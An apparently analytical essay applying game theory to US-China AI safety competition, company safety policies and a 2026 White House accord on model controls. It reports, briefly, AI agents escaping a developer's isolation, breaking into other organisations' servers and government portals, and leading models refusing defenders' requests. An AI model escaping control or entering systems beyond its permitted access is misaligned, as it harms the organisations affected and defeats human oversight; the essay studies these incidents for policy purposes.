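Arce and Sandler think that pure cases are rare. They class protection against computer viruses as "weaker-link", an intermediate case where the smallest effort counts most but additional effort by others still helps. In one of their examples of such goods, two countries can each provide a unit of protection at a cost of 2. Each country receives a benefit of 3 if one of them provides a unit, and 4 if both do. A country whose neighbour does nothing gains 1 by paying for a unit. If the neighbour has already paid, the country gets 3 for free and would be left with only 2 after paying itself. Each therefore wants the other to act, but would act alone if it had to. Game theorists call this chicken. It leads each country to wait for the other, as in the best-effort case, even though increasing the smaller effort is more valuable.

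That makes it risky to predict how governments will behave from a general impression that "everyone is only as safe as the least careful". Their behaviour can depend on how much protection the first country's effort provides.

### Safety methods and defences

The outcome is most likely to depend on the best effort when safety methods are published. Blomquist and colleagues suggest formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system behaves as specified, and techniques that make models more robust. Once someone discovers a good method, others can use it without having to rediscover it, so the paper recommends concentrating resources on a few key technical problems.

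The history of polio vaccines supports the idea, with two qualifications. Arce and Sandler note that Salk's and Sabin's vaccines were both useful, so the second-best effort was not wasted. Also, one laboratory can invent a vaccine for the world, but eradication still depends on the countries that do vaccination worst. AI safety may have the same two stages of invention and application. A researcher in London can publish a better way to isolate models, but a developer in Shenzhen or San Francisco still has to spend time and computing power on using it. Protection against an escape may therefore depend on the developer that applies the method worst, even if discovering the method depends on the best effort.

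A leading developer could also build defences for others, such as a model that finds flaws in widely used software before attackers do. If the repairs reached every user, one developer's work could protect people from lax developers everywhere. This is the strongest argument for treating defence as a best-effort good. But users have to install the repairs, and defenders need tools that will not refuse their requests, as the leading models refused Hugging Face's in July. A defence against software attacks also may not help against a new pathogen or an AI system that its developer can no longer control, so it would be reckless to rely on one country's safety efforts to prevent those harms when other countries are careless.

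### Is competition between the United States and China a stag hunt?

Babic and Wong (2026) argue in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* that competition between the two countries is more like a stag hunt. In Rousseau's story, hunters can catch a stag if they all cooperate, or a rabbit each if they do not. No hunter wants to leave the stag hunt while the others are still in it, so this is another assurance game. In their comparison, the stag represents both the avoidance of dangerous mistakes and the commercial gains from cooperation.

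The article's argument rests largely on the observation that a developer can exclude people from using a model, but one person's use need not prevent another's. That observation describes what kind of good a model is, but we can't infer from it whether China would choose strict rules if it knew that the United States had them, or the reverse. The article gives no payoffs that would answer this.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) come closer. They consider a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Supporters of racing believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument but conclude against racing. If the technology could overwhelm a superpower's armed forces, losing control of it would also threaten the country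 that built it, and a rival that learned of the project might attack to stop it. A government confident that its rival would hold back would therefore hold back too.

They add that trust need not be perfect, and that less is enough when cooperation is much better than racing. Higher stakes therefore help cooperation when they come from a shared disaster. In the three-country example, if the disaster cost each country 100 instead of 24, A would need only a 10 per cent chance that both of the others were strict, down from 42 per cent. But higher stakes can hurt cooperation when they come from losing to a rival. If the disaster still cost 24, but being strict while another country was lax cost A a further 24 in lost power, A would need to be 71 per cent sure that both of the others were strict.

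An example from Katzke and Futerman shows how little distrust it may take to start a race. In it, the United States believes that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control. It also believes there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with survival would then build it.

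Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, worked out when such a situation becomes an assurance game. In their model two countries each choose to race or to pause. A country that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, which would be ruinous for both. The key quantity is how bad that would be compared with the benefit of winning safely. For equally capable rivals in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give these results:

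- If losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both countries race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each prefers to pause if the other does and to race if the other does. This is the assurance game.
- Above about 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races.

When one country is ahead, it may prefer to pause while the country behind keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. Reassurance would not solve this, because the country behind already knows that the leader has paused. Making victory less valuable helps in all these situations. If the winner's advantage fell by 30 per cent, the two thresholds for equal rivals would drop to about 0.8 and 5.9.

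The model has only two countries, which choose once and agree on how bad a disaster would be. Roussel and colleagues expect that more countries would make a pause harder to sustain. Human extinction would presumably be far more than nine times as bad as losing a technological contest, so a government that took the 15 per cent seriously should pause whatever its rival did. Governments do not behave this way, which suggests that they put the risk much lower, doubt that superintelligence is close, or don't think in these terms.

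Others still prefer the older description of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, including Abraham, Kavner and Moon in their study for the research organisation RAND, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Root (2026), another RAND author, found in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding cumulative risks, such as misuse and loss of control, to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. The disagreement is partly about how likely and how large a shared disaster would be, which game theory cannot determine.

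The stag-hunt claim is plausible for a race to build a system that would probably escape and ruin everyone, but it is much weaker for safety processes at today's developers. A country can decline to race for superintelligence and still spend less on sandboxes or monitoring, where each lapse may pose a small danger that mostly adds to the danger from others. The prisoner's dilemma remains the better default for those decisions. Neither model fits research on safety methods well, because the difficulty there is finding someone to fund it.

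### Reassurance, payments and penalties

Information about other governments is valuable in an assurance game because it can change what a government wants to do. If A learns that B and C are strict, it becomes strict out of self-interest, and nobody has to pay or threaten it. In the original example, the same information doesn't change what A wants to do. Barrett (2016), in *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation*, found a similar contrast in environmental agreements. States coordinate fairly easily, but struggle to cooperate voluntarily and to enforce agreements when each would gain by breaking them.

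When the weakest effort decides the outcome, countries that choose first can reassure the others by being strict. Suppose A, B and C choose in turn, each seeing the earlier choices. If A and B are strict, C will be too. A and B can foresee this, so all three end up strict. Varian found the same for computer security. But when the best effort decides the outcome, going first lets a country avoid paying. A and B can openly stay lax, knowing that C will then pay 10 to avoid losing 24.

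Each side's beliefs about its rival therefore matter. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and warn that an American race could provoke it to do so. They recommend that the United States improve safety on its own as well as through cooperation. If the two countries are in an assurance game, that advice is sound even for a selfish government, and speeches about winning no matter what are dangerous because the other side may believe them. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, American restraint would give China no new reason for restraint. Reassurance also has to be true, because a country that is strict while another secretly stays lax ends at −34, the worst result in the table.

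Payments and penalties work in cases where reassurance does not. In the original example, a reward or fine of 3 would be enough to make A strict. B and C each gain 8 from A's strictness, so they could pay 1.50 each and still be 6.50 better off, although each would prefer the other to pay the whole amount. When the outcome depends on the best effort, the countries could each pay about 3.33 to share the cost of one developer's work.

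Payments between countries can help even when the outcome depends on the weakest effort, if one country finds strict rules unusually expensive. Suppose they cost C 30 instead of 10. C would stay lax even if it were certain that A and B would be strict, so reassurance would not help, and A and B would have no reason to be strict either. But if A and B each paid C 4 to be strict, C would end at −22 and A and B at −14 each, which is better for all three than the −24 they each get when all are lax.

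Varian also finds that the best legal penalty for computer failures depends on how efforts combine. Where efforts add up, it is best to fine whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply, by an amount equal to everyone else's losses. Where the outcome depends on the weakest effort, simply making people pay for failures is not enough in general, so Varian recommends a standard of due care, with liability only for those who fall below it. Each party then also knows how much care to expect from the others.

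## Can a shared danger push standards up without an agreement?

A country with enough to lose from an accident doesn't need payments, threats or promises from other countries to make its own developers careful. This is the simplest reason to expect global harms to raise standards, and one change to the three-country example shows it.

### One country with a lot to lose

Suppose A is richer than B and C and depends more on computers, so A bears 12 of every 24 in harm and B and C bear 6 each. Strict rules still cost 10. A adopts them whatever the others do, because they spare it 12 in harm. B and C stay lax, since adopting strict rules would spare each of them only 6.

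| Rules | A | B | C | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lax | −36 | −18 | −18 | −72 |
| Only A strict | −34 | −12 | −12 | −58 |
| All strict | −10 | −10 | −10 | −30 |
| All strict, and A pays B and C 5 each | −20 | −5 | −5 | −30 |

The economist Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), called a group like this "privileged" because at least one member gains so much from a public good that it will provide some of it even if no other member contributes. When only A is strict, it ends at −34, while B and C benefit from its strictness and end at −12. Olson described this pattern as a tendency for the small to exploit the great. He and Richard Zeckhauser later used the same reasoning to explain why the larger members of NATO spent a larger share of their income on defence.

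A's strict rules make the world 14 better off, but they give B and C no new reason to tighten theirs, so two thirds of the harm remains. A can reduce it further by paying them to adopt strict rules. Each needs a little over 4 to make that worthwhile, and A gains 12 from each country that accepts, so a payment of 5 to each leaves everyone better off than when A is strict alone.

Neither the United States nor China clearly has half of the world's exposure. The United States produces about a quarter of world output and has about 4 per cent of the world's people. China has roughly a sixth of each. If harm followed output, the United States would bear 6 of every 24 units of harm and China 4, so neither would accept rules that cost it 10. At that cost, a country would act alone only if it bore at least about 42 per cent of the harm.

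Output may be a poor guide, though. An attack on cloud services would probably hit American companies hardest, as the July incident at OpenAI did. Axios reports that about 40 per cent of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so an accident that destroyed confidence in the technology could do exceptional damage in the United States. But a long delay in training could also hurt shareholders. Heavy investment in AI raises the cost of both strict rules and accidents, and it isn't obvious which rises more.

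The argument is much stronger for a danger that could kill everyone, because even a small share of that harm is enormous. American agencies value preventing one death at more than $10 million when they assess regulations. With 340 million people, a precaution that cut the chance of human extinction by one in ten thousand would be worth about $340 billion to the United States, counting only Americans alive today. That is surely more than better sandboxes and monitoring would cost at every American developer. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on such risks than governments choose.

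If that is right, a selfish government that believed there was even a tiny risk of extinction would regulate its developers strictly, and a lax government probably does not believe in the risk. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

The American government has restrained its own companies without waiting for China, at least over the release of finished models. In the summer of 2026, according to Nolan, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT‑5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. A government that cared only about the success of its leading companies would be unlikely to do this. But the restrictions covered who could use a model and did not address how OpenAI isolated the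 models it was testing.

### Experiments with a shared disaster

Countries that each have too little at stake to act alone might still act together if they feared the same disaster. Researchers have tested whether fear is enough by giving volunteers real money and having them face a common danger.

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) put students into groups of six and gave each player €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account held at least €120 at the end, an average of €20 from each player, everyone kept the money they had left. If it held less, they lost all of it with a probability the researchers had announced beforehand. Ten groups played at each level of risk.

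| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | Expected money if nobody pays | Money left if everyone pays €20 | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

In the bottom row, the players had no financial reason to reach the target. The top row is more worrying because half of the groups failed, even though success would have left everyone far better off and the players could see after each round how much the others had paid. These groups missed by only a little, which suggests that the players understood the danger and each hoped somebody else would pay the last few euros.

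Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) made the danger itself uncertain in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty*. Players in groups of ten could buy chips for a common pool. Each player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each, and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool returned €0.05 to each player, but if the pool held fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost €15. Before contributing, players could propose a target and pledge a contribution, but neither was binding.

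Eight of ten groups avoided the disaster when they knew the threshold. Most still avoided it when the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, cooperation collapsed, and the average pool fell below 100 chips, too few to avoid the disaster at any possible threshold.

A player's own costs explain the difference. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the other nine players have supplied 135 chips. The last 15 chips cost €6 and save the buyer €15, so they are worth buying. When the threshold is uncertain, one more €1 chip lowers the chance of disaster by about one percentage point. The buyer gains 15 cents from the lower risk, plus the 5 cents that every chip returns. The chip is worth €2 to the whole group, but a player who counts only private gains won't buy it.

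The same thing happens in the original three-country example, where each country bears a third of the harm. Suppose a disaster would do 24 units of harm to each country, and it strikes once enough developers are lax. If everyone knows that one lax developer is enough, the countries are in the assurance game. If everyone knows that it takes all three, the best effort decides the outcome. But if one, two and three are equally likely to be enough, each extra lax developer raises the chance of disaster by a third and adds 8 units to each country's expected harm. These numbers match the original table, so uncertainty about the threshold turns the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma, in which every country is better off lax whatever the others do.

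AI is much closer to the uncertain condition. Nobody knows how many careless tests the world can survive, or how capable a model must be before an escape becomes uncontrollable. Companies have tried to write down their own thresholds. OpenAI's safety policy includes a "critical" level of risk at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. Several outside experts thought the July incident might have reached that level, Nolan reported at the end of the month, but OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. Two rival governments would find it even harder to agree on a threshold in advance.

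In a later experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) found that groups often cooperated when the range of possible thresholds was narrow and almost always failed to when it was wide. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, by contrast, did little to reduce cooperation in the laboratory. Research showing which capabilities make an escape dangerous might therefore do more for cooperation than more warnings about how bad the consequences would be.

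Students playing for a few euros differ from governments, which can talk for years, punish each other in other areas and learn from near misses. The players had no small accident to learn from before the large one. Nuclear power shows how an industry behaved after a real accident.

### Nuclear power after Chernobyl

The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 spread radioactive fallout over much of Europe and harmed nuclear companies that had nothing to do with it. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the following year, and Italy closed its reactors. Operators elsewhere could see that another accident abroad might put them out of business.

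In 1989 operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Teams of engineers from other members visit a power station, watch how its staff work and give its managers a confidential report. WANO has no legal power to make anyone follow its advice. Reviews were voluntary at first but later became a regular part of membership, and WANO made them more frequent after the Fukushima accident in 2011.

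American utilities had already built a similar body after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The political scientist Joseph Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that it worked because each company's future depended on the worst-run plant in the industry. Executives also faced embarrassment, since they heard in front of their peers how their plants compared with others. Regulation and insurance added to the pressure. A federal regulator could act against a plant that ignored criticism, and the industry's insurer linked premiums to the inspectors' ratings.

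Inspections were not enough when the owner of a dangerous reactor could not afford repairs. At their 1992 Munich summit, G7 leaders backed a programme to make Soviet-designed reactors safer, and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development opened a fund for it the next year. Western governments spent more than a billion dollars during the 1990s on fire protection, staff training, simulators and new equipment. These payments resemble those in the last row of the first table, in that countries downwind of a danger found it worthwhile to pay for precautions in places they did not govern.

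Standards did rise, though unevenly. Ukraine shut the last working reactor at Chernobyl in 2000. Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia closed their oldest Soviet-designed reactors as a condition of joining the European Union. Russia, with no membership to gain, kept running modified reactors of the Chernobyl type for decades. Some donors worried that their money was prolonging the life of reactors they wanted closed.

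AI developers could inspect each other's safety practices, as nuclear power operators do. An engineer who spent two weeks watching how another company isolates its models would probably notice weaknesses that a written audit misses. But OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and a visiting engineer might see the methods that give the host its lead. Nuclear operators don't have this problem when a power station in Ohio shares good practice with one in Ukraine, because the two serve different customers.

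Payments look even less promising between the United States and China. The countries that received them in the 1990s were short of money, and several wanted to join a group the donors belonged to, but neither superpower is in that position. Nuclear accidents were also easier to trace than AI incidents. Instruments in Sweden detected fallout from Chernobyl within two days, before the Soviet government had admitted the accident, whereas Hugging Face could not tell whose model had broken into its servers.

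The precedent shows only that a shared danger can lead companies to inspect each other and rich countries to help poor ones, without a treaty that sets common standards. The process began only after a catastrophe, and much of the later improvement was due to regulators, insurers and the attraction of the European Union.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

The July 2026 incident did little damage by comparison, but people inside the AI companies reacted within days. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by employees of leading developers, appeared on 28 July with 1,134 signatures (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The number later reached 1,386. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape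 the wording.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". These tools would include ways to check that every company was slowing down. The statement's main concern is AI that automates AI research, which could make systems more capable faster than people can learn to understand or control them. It does not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signatories want the option of slowing development later, not a pause.

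This much agreement among rivals is good evidence that people who understand the technology take the danger seriously. But the statement is also evidence against the idea that shared danger is enough to change behaviour, because it describes both companies and countries as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that nobody is willing to stop unilaterally. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, wrote that the plan works only if it is international. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, was more hopeful about acting early, and wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government became involved.

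The dispute sharpened in September, when Amodei published an essay urging companies to slow down. *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White) reports that major developers backed the call while policymakers in different countries remained divided. Sacks responded that the companies should slow down and stop asking for anything in return, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

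Sacks also preferred product liability to having officials approve models. Liability gives a company a reason to avoid harming its customers, and courts can apply it without any foreign government's help. But it doesn't fit safety processes well. The research model behind most of the July attacks was never a product, and the companies whose servers it entered had not bought it.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

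On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

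- Internal controls monitor what models can do, and how well aligned they are, during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company makes its own assessment.
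- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

These are process standards that apply before a model goes on sale. The clause about unintended access describes the failure at OpenAI, and Anthropic and Meta had by then disclosed incidents of their own. So the American government had asked its leading AI companies for stricter processes without any promise from China. Within days, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had turned down proposals for cooperation. The accord is hard to explain if governments always wait for each other to act.

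This is less surprising if the controls are cheap, since even a free-riding government wants precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent at home. Audits and monitoring teams may well be cheap enough. None of the four layers requires a company to delay training, which would be much more expensive.

The companies may also have signed for commercial reasons. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as a formal version of industry self-regulation after a series of safety failures. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the signing that "safety is how trust is earned". Like the nuclear operators, AI companies can lose customers because of a competitor's accident. They may have hoped, too, that a voluntary accord would make stricter laws less likely.

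The September text had no deadlines, but the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

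### Is the accord better than waiting for an international deal?

The best argument for the accord is that most of the world's leading developers could start improving safety under it within months, while a treaty could take years. The controls would be useful even if China never signed a treaty. If a monitoring team stops the next agent before it reaches the internet, people everywhere are safer, regardless of what developers in Shenzhen do.

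Acting together also lowers the cost for the companies. Suppose strict processes cost a developer 10 when it adopts them alone, but 3 of that is business lost to another American company, so the country loses only 7. If the country's own share is 8, as in the original example, it gains by asking all its developers to be strict, even though each would lose by going first. A domestic agreement can solve this part of the problem without anyone abroad signing it.

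The voluntary approach has support outside the administration. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" from the White House and leading companies a path to self-regulation and a positive step in many ways. Londono also found that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

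Critics reply that a company can satisfy the accord without becoming much safer. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the American communications regulator, objects that developers can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements. A company that hired a lenient auditor, or ignored a strict one, would risk embarrassment and perhaps the administration's displeasure. The risk of embarrassment worked on American nuclear operators partly because a regulator with legal powers backed the inspectors.

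The events at OpenAI lend this objection some support. Basu recounts that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that people inside the company had warned its executives about safety months before the first break-ins, and that the executives had dismissed the warnings. Another internal team would not have helped if the same executives could ignore it. A board committee that hears directly from the auditors might help, if its members are independent in practice and know what to ask.

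The accord says that laws or regulations may eventually make sense, so it could be a first step towards binding rules. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. If Congress agrees with Amodei, the standards that companies write this winter could become the draft of a law, but if it agrees with Sacks, the accord could delay the stricter rules that costly precautions need. On balance, signing was better than waiting, because nothing in the accord prevents a later law or treaty, and no one was ready to sign a stricter agreement in September.

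The other objection is that the accord binds no foreign developer. Z.ai and its Chinese competitors did not sign, and neither did any European company. Some large American developers, including Amazon and Microsoft, did not sign either. If the total harm is the sum of the harm from each developer, this is a limitation but no reason to reject the accord, since each careful developer still removes its own part of the danger. The defect is much more serious if the outcome depends on the weakest effort.

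In that case, the accord's value would depend on whether it gave other governments a reason to follow. It might do so if they could see that American developers had become stricter. But the internal teams and auditors report to each company's board. None of the four layers requires a company to publish what the teams and auditors find, so officials in Beijing would have to rely on the companies' own claims.

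## What does a country or company lose by being strict alone?

A country that adopts strict rules alone pays for the precautions, as A does in the three-country example. It may also fall behind a rival, and some of the danger it removes at home may reappear abroad. Companies have the same worries. The safety policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all make some precautions depend on what competitors do.

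### Free-riding and racing

Countries can free-ride on their friends. Denmark would not feel threatened if Canada had the better AI developer, but it might still leave strict rules to Canada and enjoy the protection. Racing, by contrast, comes from caring about who is ahead. A government in a race may think a precaution is worthwhile and still refuse it because the delay would let a rival catch up.

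Changing the three-country example can separate racing from free-riding. Suppose strict rules cost 7 instead of 10, so that A has no reason to free-ride. Suppose also that A fears falling behind, and loses 5 in security and influence if it is strict while another country is lax. If A were more ambitious, it would also gain 5 from being lax while both others were strict.

| A's concerns | B and C strict: A strict | B and C strict: A lax | B and C lax: A strict | B and C lax: A lax |
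|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm and cost only | −7 | −8 | −23 | −24 |
| Also fears falling behind | −7 | −8 | −28 | −24 |
| Also hopes to get ahead | −7 | −3 | −28 | −24 |

Without rivalry, A is strict whatever the others do. If A fears falling behind, the situation becomes an assurance game, in which A is strict only if it expects both of the others to be strict. If A also hopes to get ahead, it stays lax whatever it expects from the others, so reassurance doesn't change its choice. A government that wants to win can always say it is afraid of losing, so outsiders can't tell from its speeches which game it is playing.

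Fear of a rival's lead and free-riding also have different remedies. If the United States and China agreed to share the benefits of the most advanced models, each would have less to fear from the other's lead. But a country would still free-ride wherever it would lose more by taking precautions than from its own share of the harm.

### Leakage

In the original example, A's strict rules remove 24 of harm. Suppose they also send some customers and engineers to developers in B and C, whose larger operations add 6. Worldwide harm then falls by only 18, and A is spared 6 instead of 8. If leakage rose above about 58 per cent, the rules would cost more than the worldwide harm they prevented. Leakage could even exceed 100 per cent if the rivals who take over the work are more careless, in which case A's rules would increase worldwide harm.

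In 2014, Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion pooled 25 studies of leakage from carbon rules. Without a charge on imports to counteract it, typical estimates ranged from 5 to 25 per cent and averaged 14 per cent. At 14 per cent, A's rules would still have most of their intended effect. But those figures come largely from simulations of steel, cement and energy markets, and an AI developer depends on staff, chips and customers, which move differently.

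Engineers move easily between nearby companies. Someone frustrated by a pause at Anthropic could be working at OpenAI, in the same city, within weeks, but moving to Beijing is a much bigger step. Strictness can also attract people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that other companies became more interested in the practice after candidates cited it as their reason for turning those companies down.

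Chips that one American developer gives up can go to another, but export controls limit what Chinese developers can buy. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power as China. A leading American laboratory has perhaps 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. The American laboratory could therefore give up some speed for safety and still keep pace. This argument would be weaker if export controls failed, or if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs separate.

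A strict developer can lose customers, since they can switch models in an afternoon if a rival sells something better. But careless developers lose time too. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026. By then, OpenAI's agents had taken over a German software wiki and entered an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, and the company notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity. Working at a steadier pace might not have taken OpenAI any longer.

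Between the United States and China, leakage may even run in reverse. Chinese developers learn from American models through distillation (training a model on another model's answers), and they could also steal weights. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* forecasts that a slowdown in America would slow China too, because China would have less to copy. Parrack adds that a lead is illusory if a rival can take it overnight, so time spent on security protects the lead.

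A company that acts alone probably suffers more leakage than the United States would, because staff, chips and customers move freely between American developers.

### How a rival reacts to caution

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the best-known model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI system. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, which is the chance that its system will not cause a disaster if it wins. Each point of safety lowers a team's speed by one point, and the fastest team wins.

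In the model, a safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A safe win by another team is worth less than 1, and the shortfall is the "enmity" between teams. If enmity were zero, no team would mind losing and all would choose full safety, so the model covers racing but not free-riding.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is 30 points ahead and enmity is 0.6. If the leader chooses 50 per cent safety, the follower can overtake only by dropping to just under 20 per cent, which would be worth just under 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 half of the time, or 0.2, so the follower doesn't try. The balance tips if the leader is any more careful:

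| Leader's safety | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Leader | 30% | 70% |
| 50% | Leader | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | Follower | just under 30% | about 70% |
| 80% | Follower | just under 50% | about 50% |
| 100% | Follower | just under 70% | about 30% |

The leader can choose a safety level up to its lead divided by the enmity, here 0.3/0.6, or 50 per cent, without losing. If it goes slightly higher, it loses to a much less careful rival and the risk of disaster rises. If it goes higher still, the follower can win while cutting fewer corners, so the risk falls again. A leader that cared only about preventing disaster would choose full safety and lose, while one that also wants to win stops at 50 per cent.

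A longer lead or less enmity raises the limit, and more competitors lower it. If teams know nobody's capability, including their own, and capabilities can differ by up to 60 points, two teams with the same enmity each choose 50 per cent safety and five teams choose 20 per cent. If two teams know each other's capability as well as their own, average safety falls from 50 to 33 per cent, because close rivals discover how close they are. This is a reason for caution about publishing capability rankings more than about publishing safety records.

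The percentages mean little, since the model assumes that a team with no safety is certain to cause a disaster. It also assumes that only the winner can cause one. *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research* (2022), by Robert Trager and colleagues, drops that second assumption. In their model, developers divide resources between safety and performance. Better performance makes a developer more likely to win but makes its system harder to keep safe, and a disaster caused by any developer hurts everyone.

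In a contest like this, greater care by one country gives its rival more reason to be careful, because a disaster caused by someone else is less likely to make the rival's care useless. It also gives the rival more reason to try to win, because winning is worth more if the world survives. These effects roughly cancel, so the performance that the careful country gives up matters most.

Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. A rival with 1 unit of performance, facing a leader with 2, gains 2.2 percentage points by adding a tenth of a unit. If the leader slows to 1, the same addition gains the rival 2.4 points, so the rival has more reason to hurry. If the leader slows further to 0.5 and falls behind, the gain drops to 2.1 points and the rival has a little less reason to hurry. A leader's caution therefore encourages haste when it makes the race closer,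 though the effect in this example is small.

Trager and colleagues also found that cheaper safety methods do not always make the world safer, because developers can spend the savings on performance. Research that lowers the cost of strict rules may therefore not end free-riding on its own.

### Anthropic's conditional commitments

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, which separates the precautions Anthropic will take regardless of what other developers do from those it recommends for the whole industry.

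Anthropic explains the change in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers "with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

The division between what Anthropic does alone and what it recommends for the whole industry broadly follows cost. When it announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had introduced its existing safeguards against biological and chemical misuse alone and at reasonable cost. It feared that stronger measures might be impossible without collective action. Anthropic made protecting model weights from theft by well-resourced states a recommendation for the industry, which makes some sense because thieves can turn to a less secure company.

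Version 3.4, in force from 8 July 2026, contains three promises that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument, it will at least match their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does.
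- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

"Highly capable" is a demanding term. It covers a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that has plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress.

The promise about a clear lead follows the logic of *Racing to the Precipice*, where the leader can spend its lead on safety. A player in an assurance game would make the promise to match careful competitors, but a free rider would not. But the condition is hard to satisfy. If Anthropic had six such competitors and each had an independent 80 per cent chance of supplying strong evidence, the chance that all six did would be only 26 per cent.

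The policy contains no firm promise to delay in the situation between these two cases, where there are several close competitors and some are careless. That situation looks a lot like the present one. Anthropic does say it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances. If it relies heavily on competitors' risks to justify going ahead, its board and an independent trust must approve the decision.

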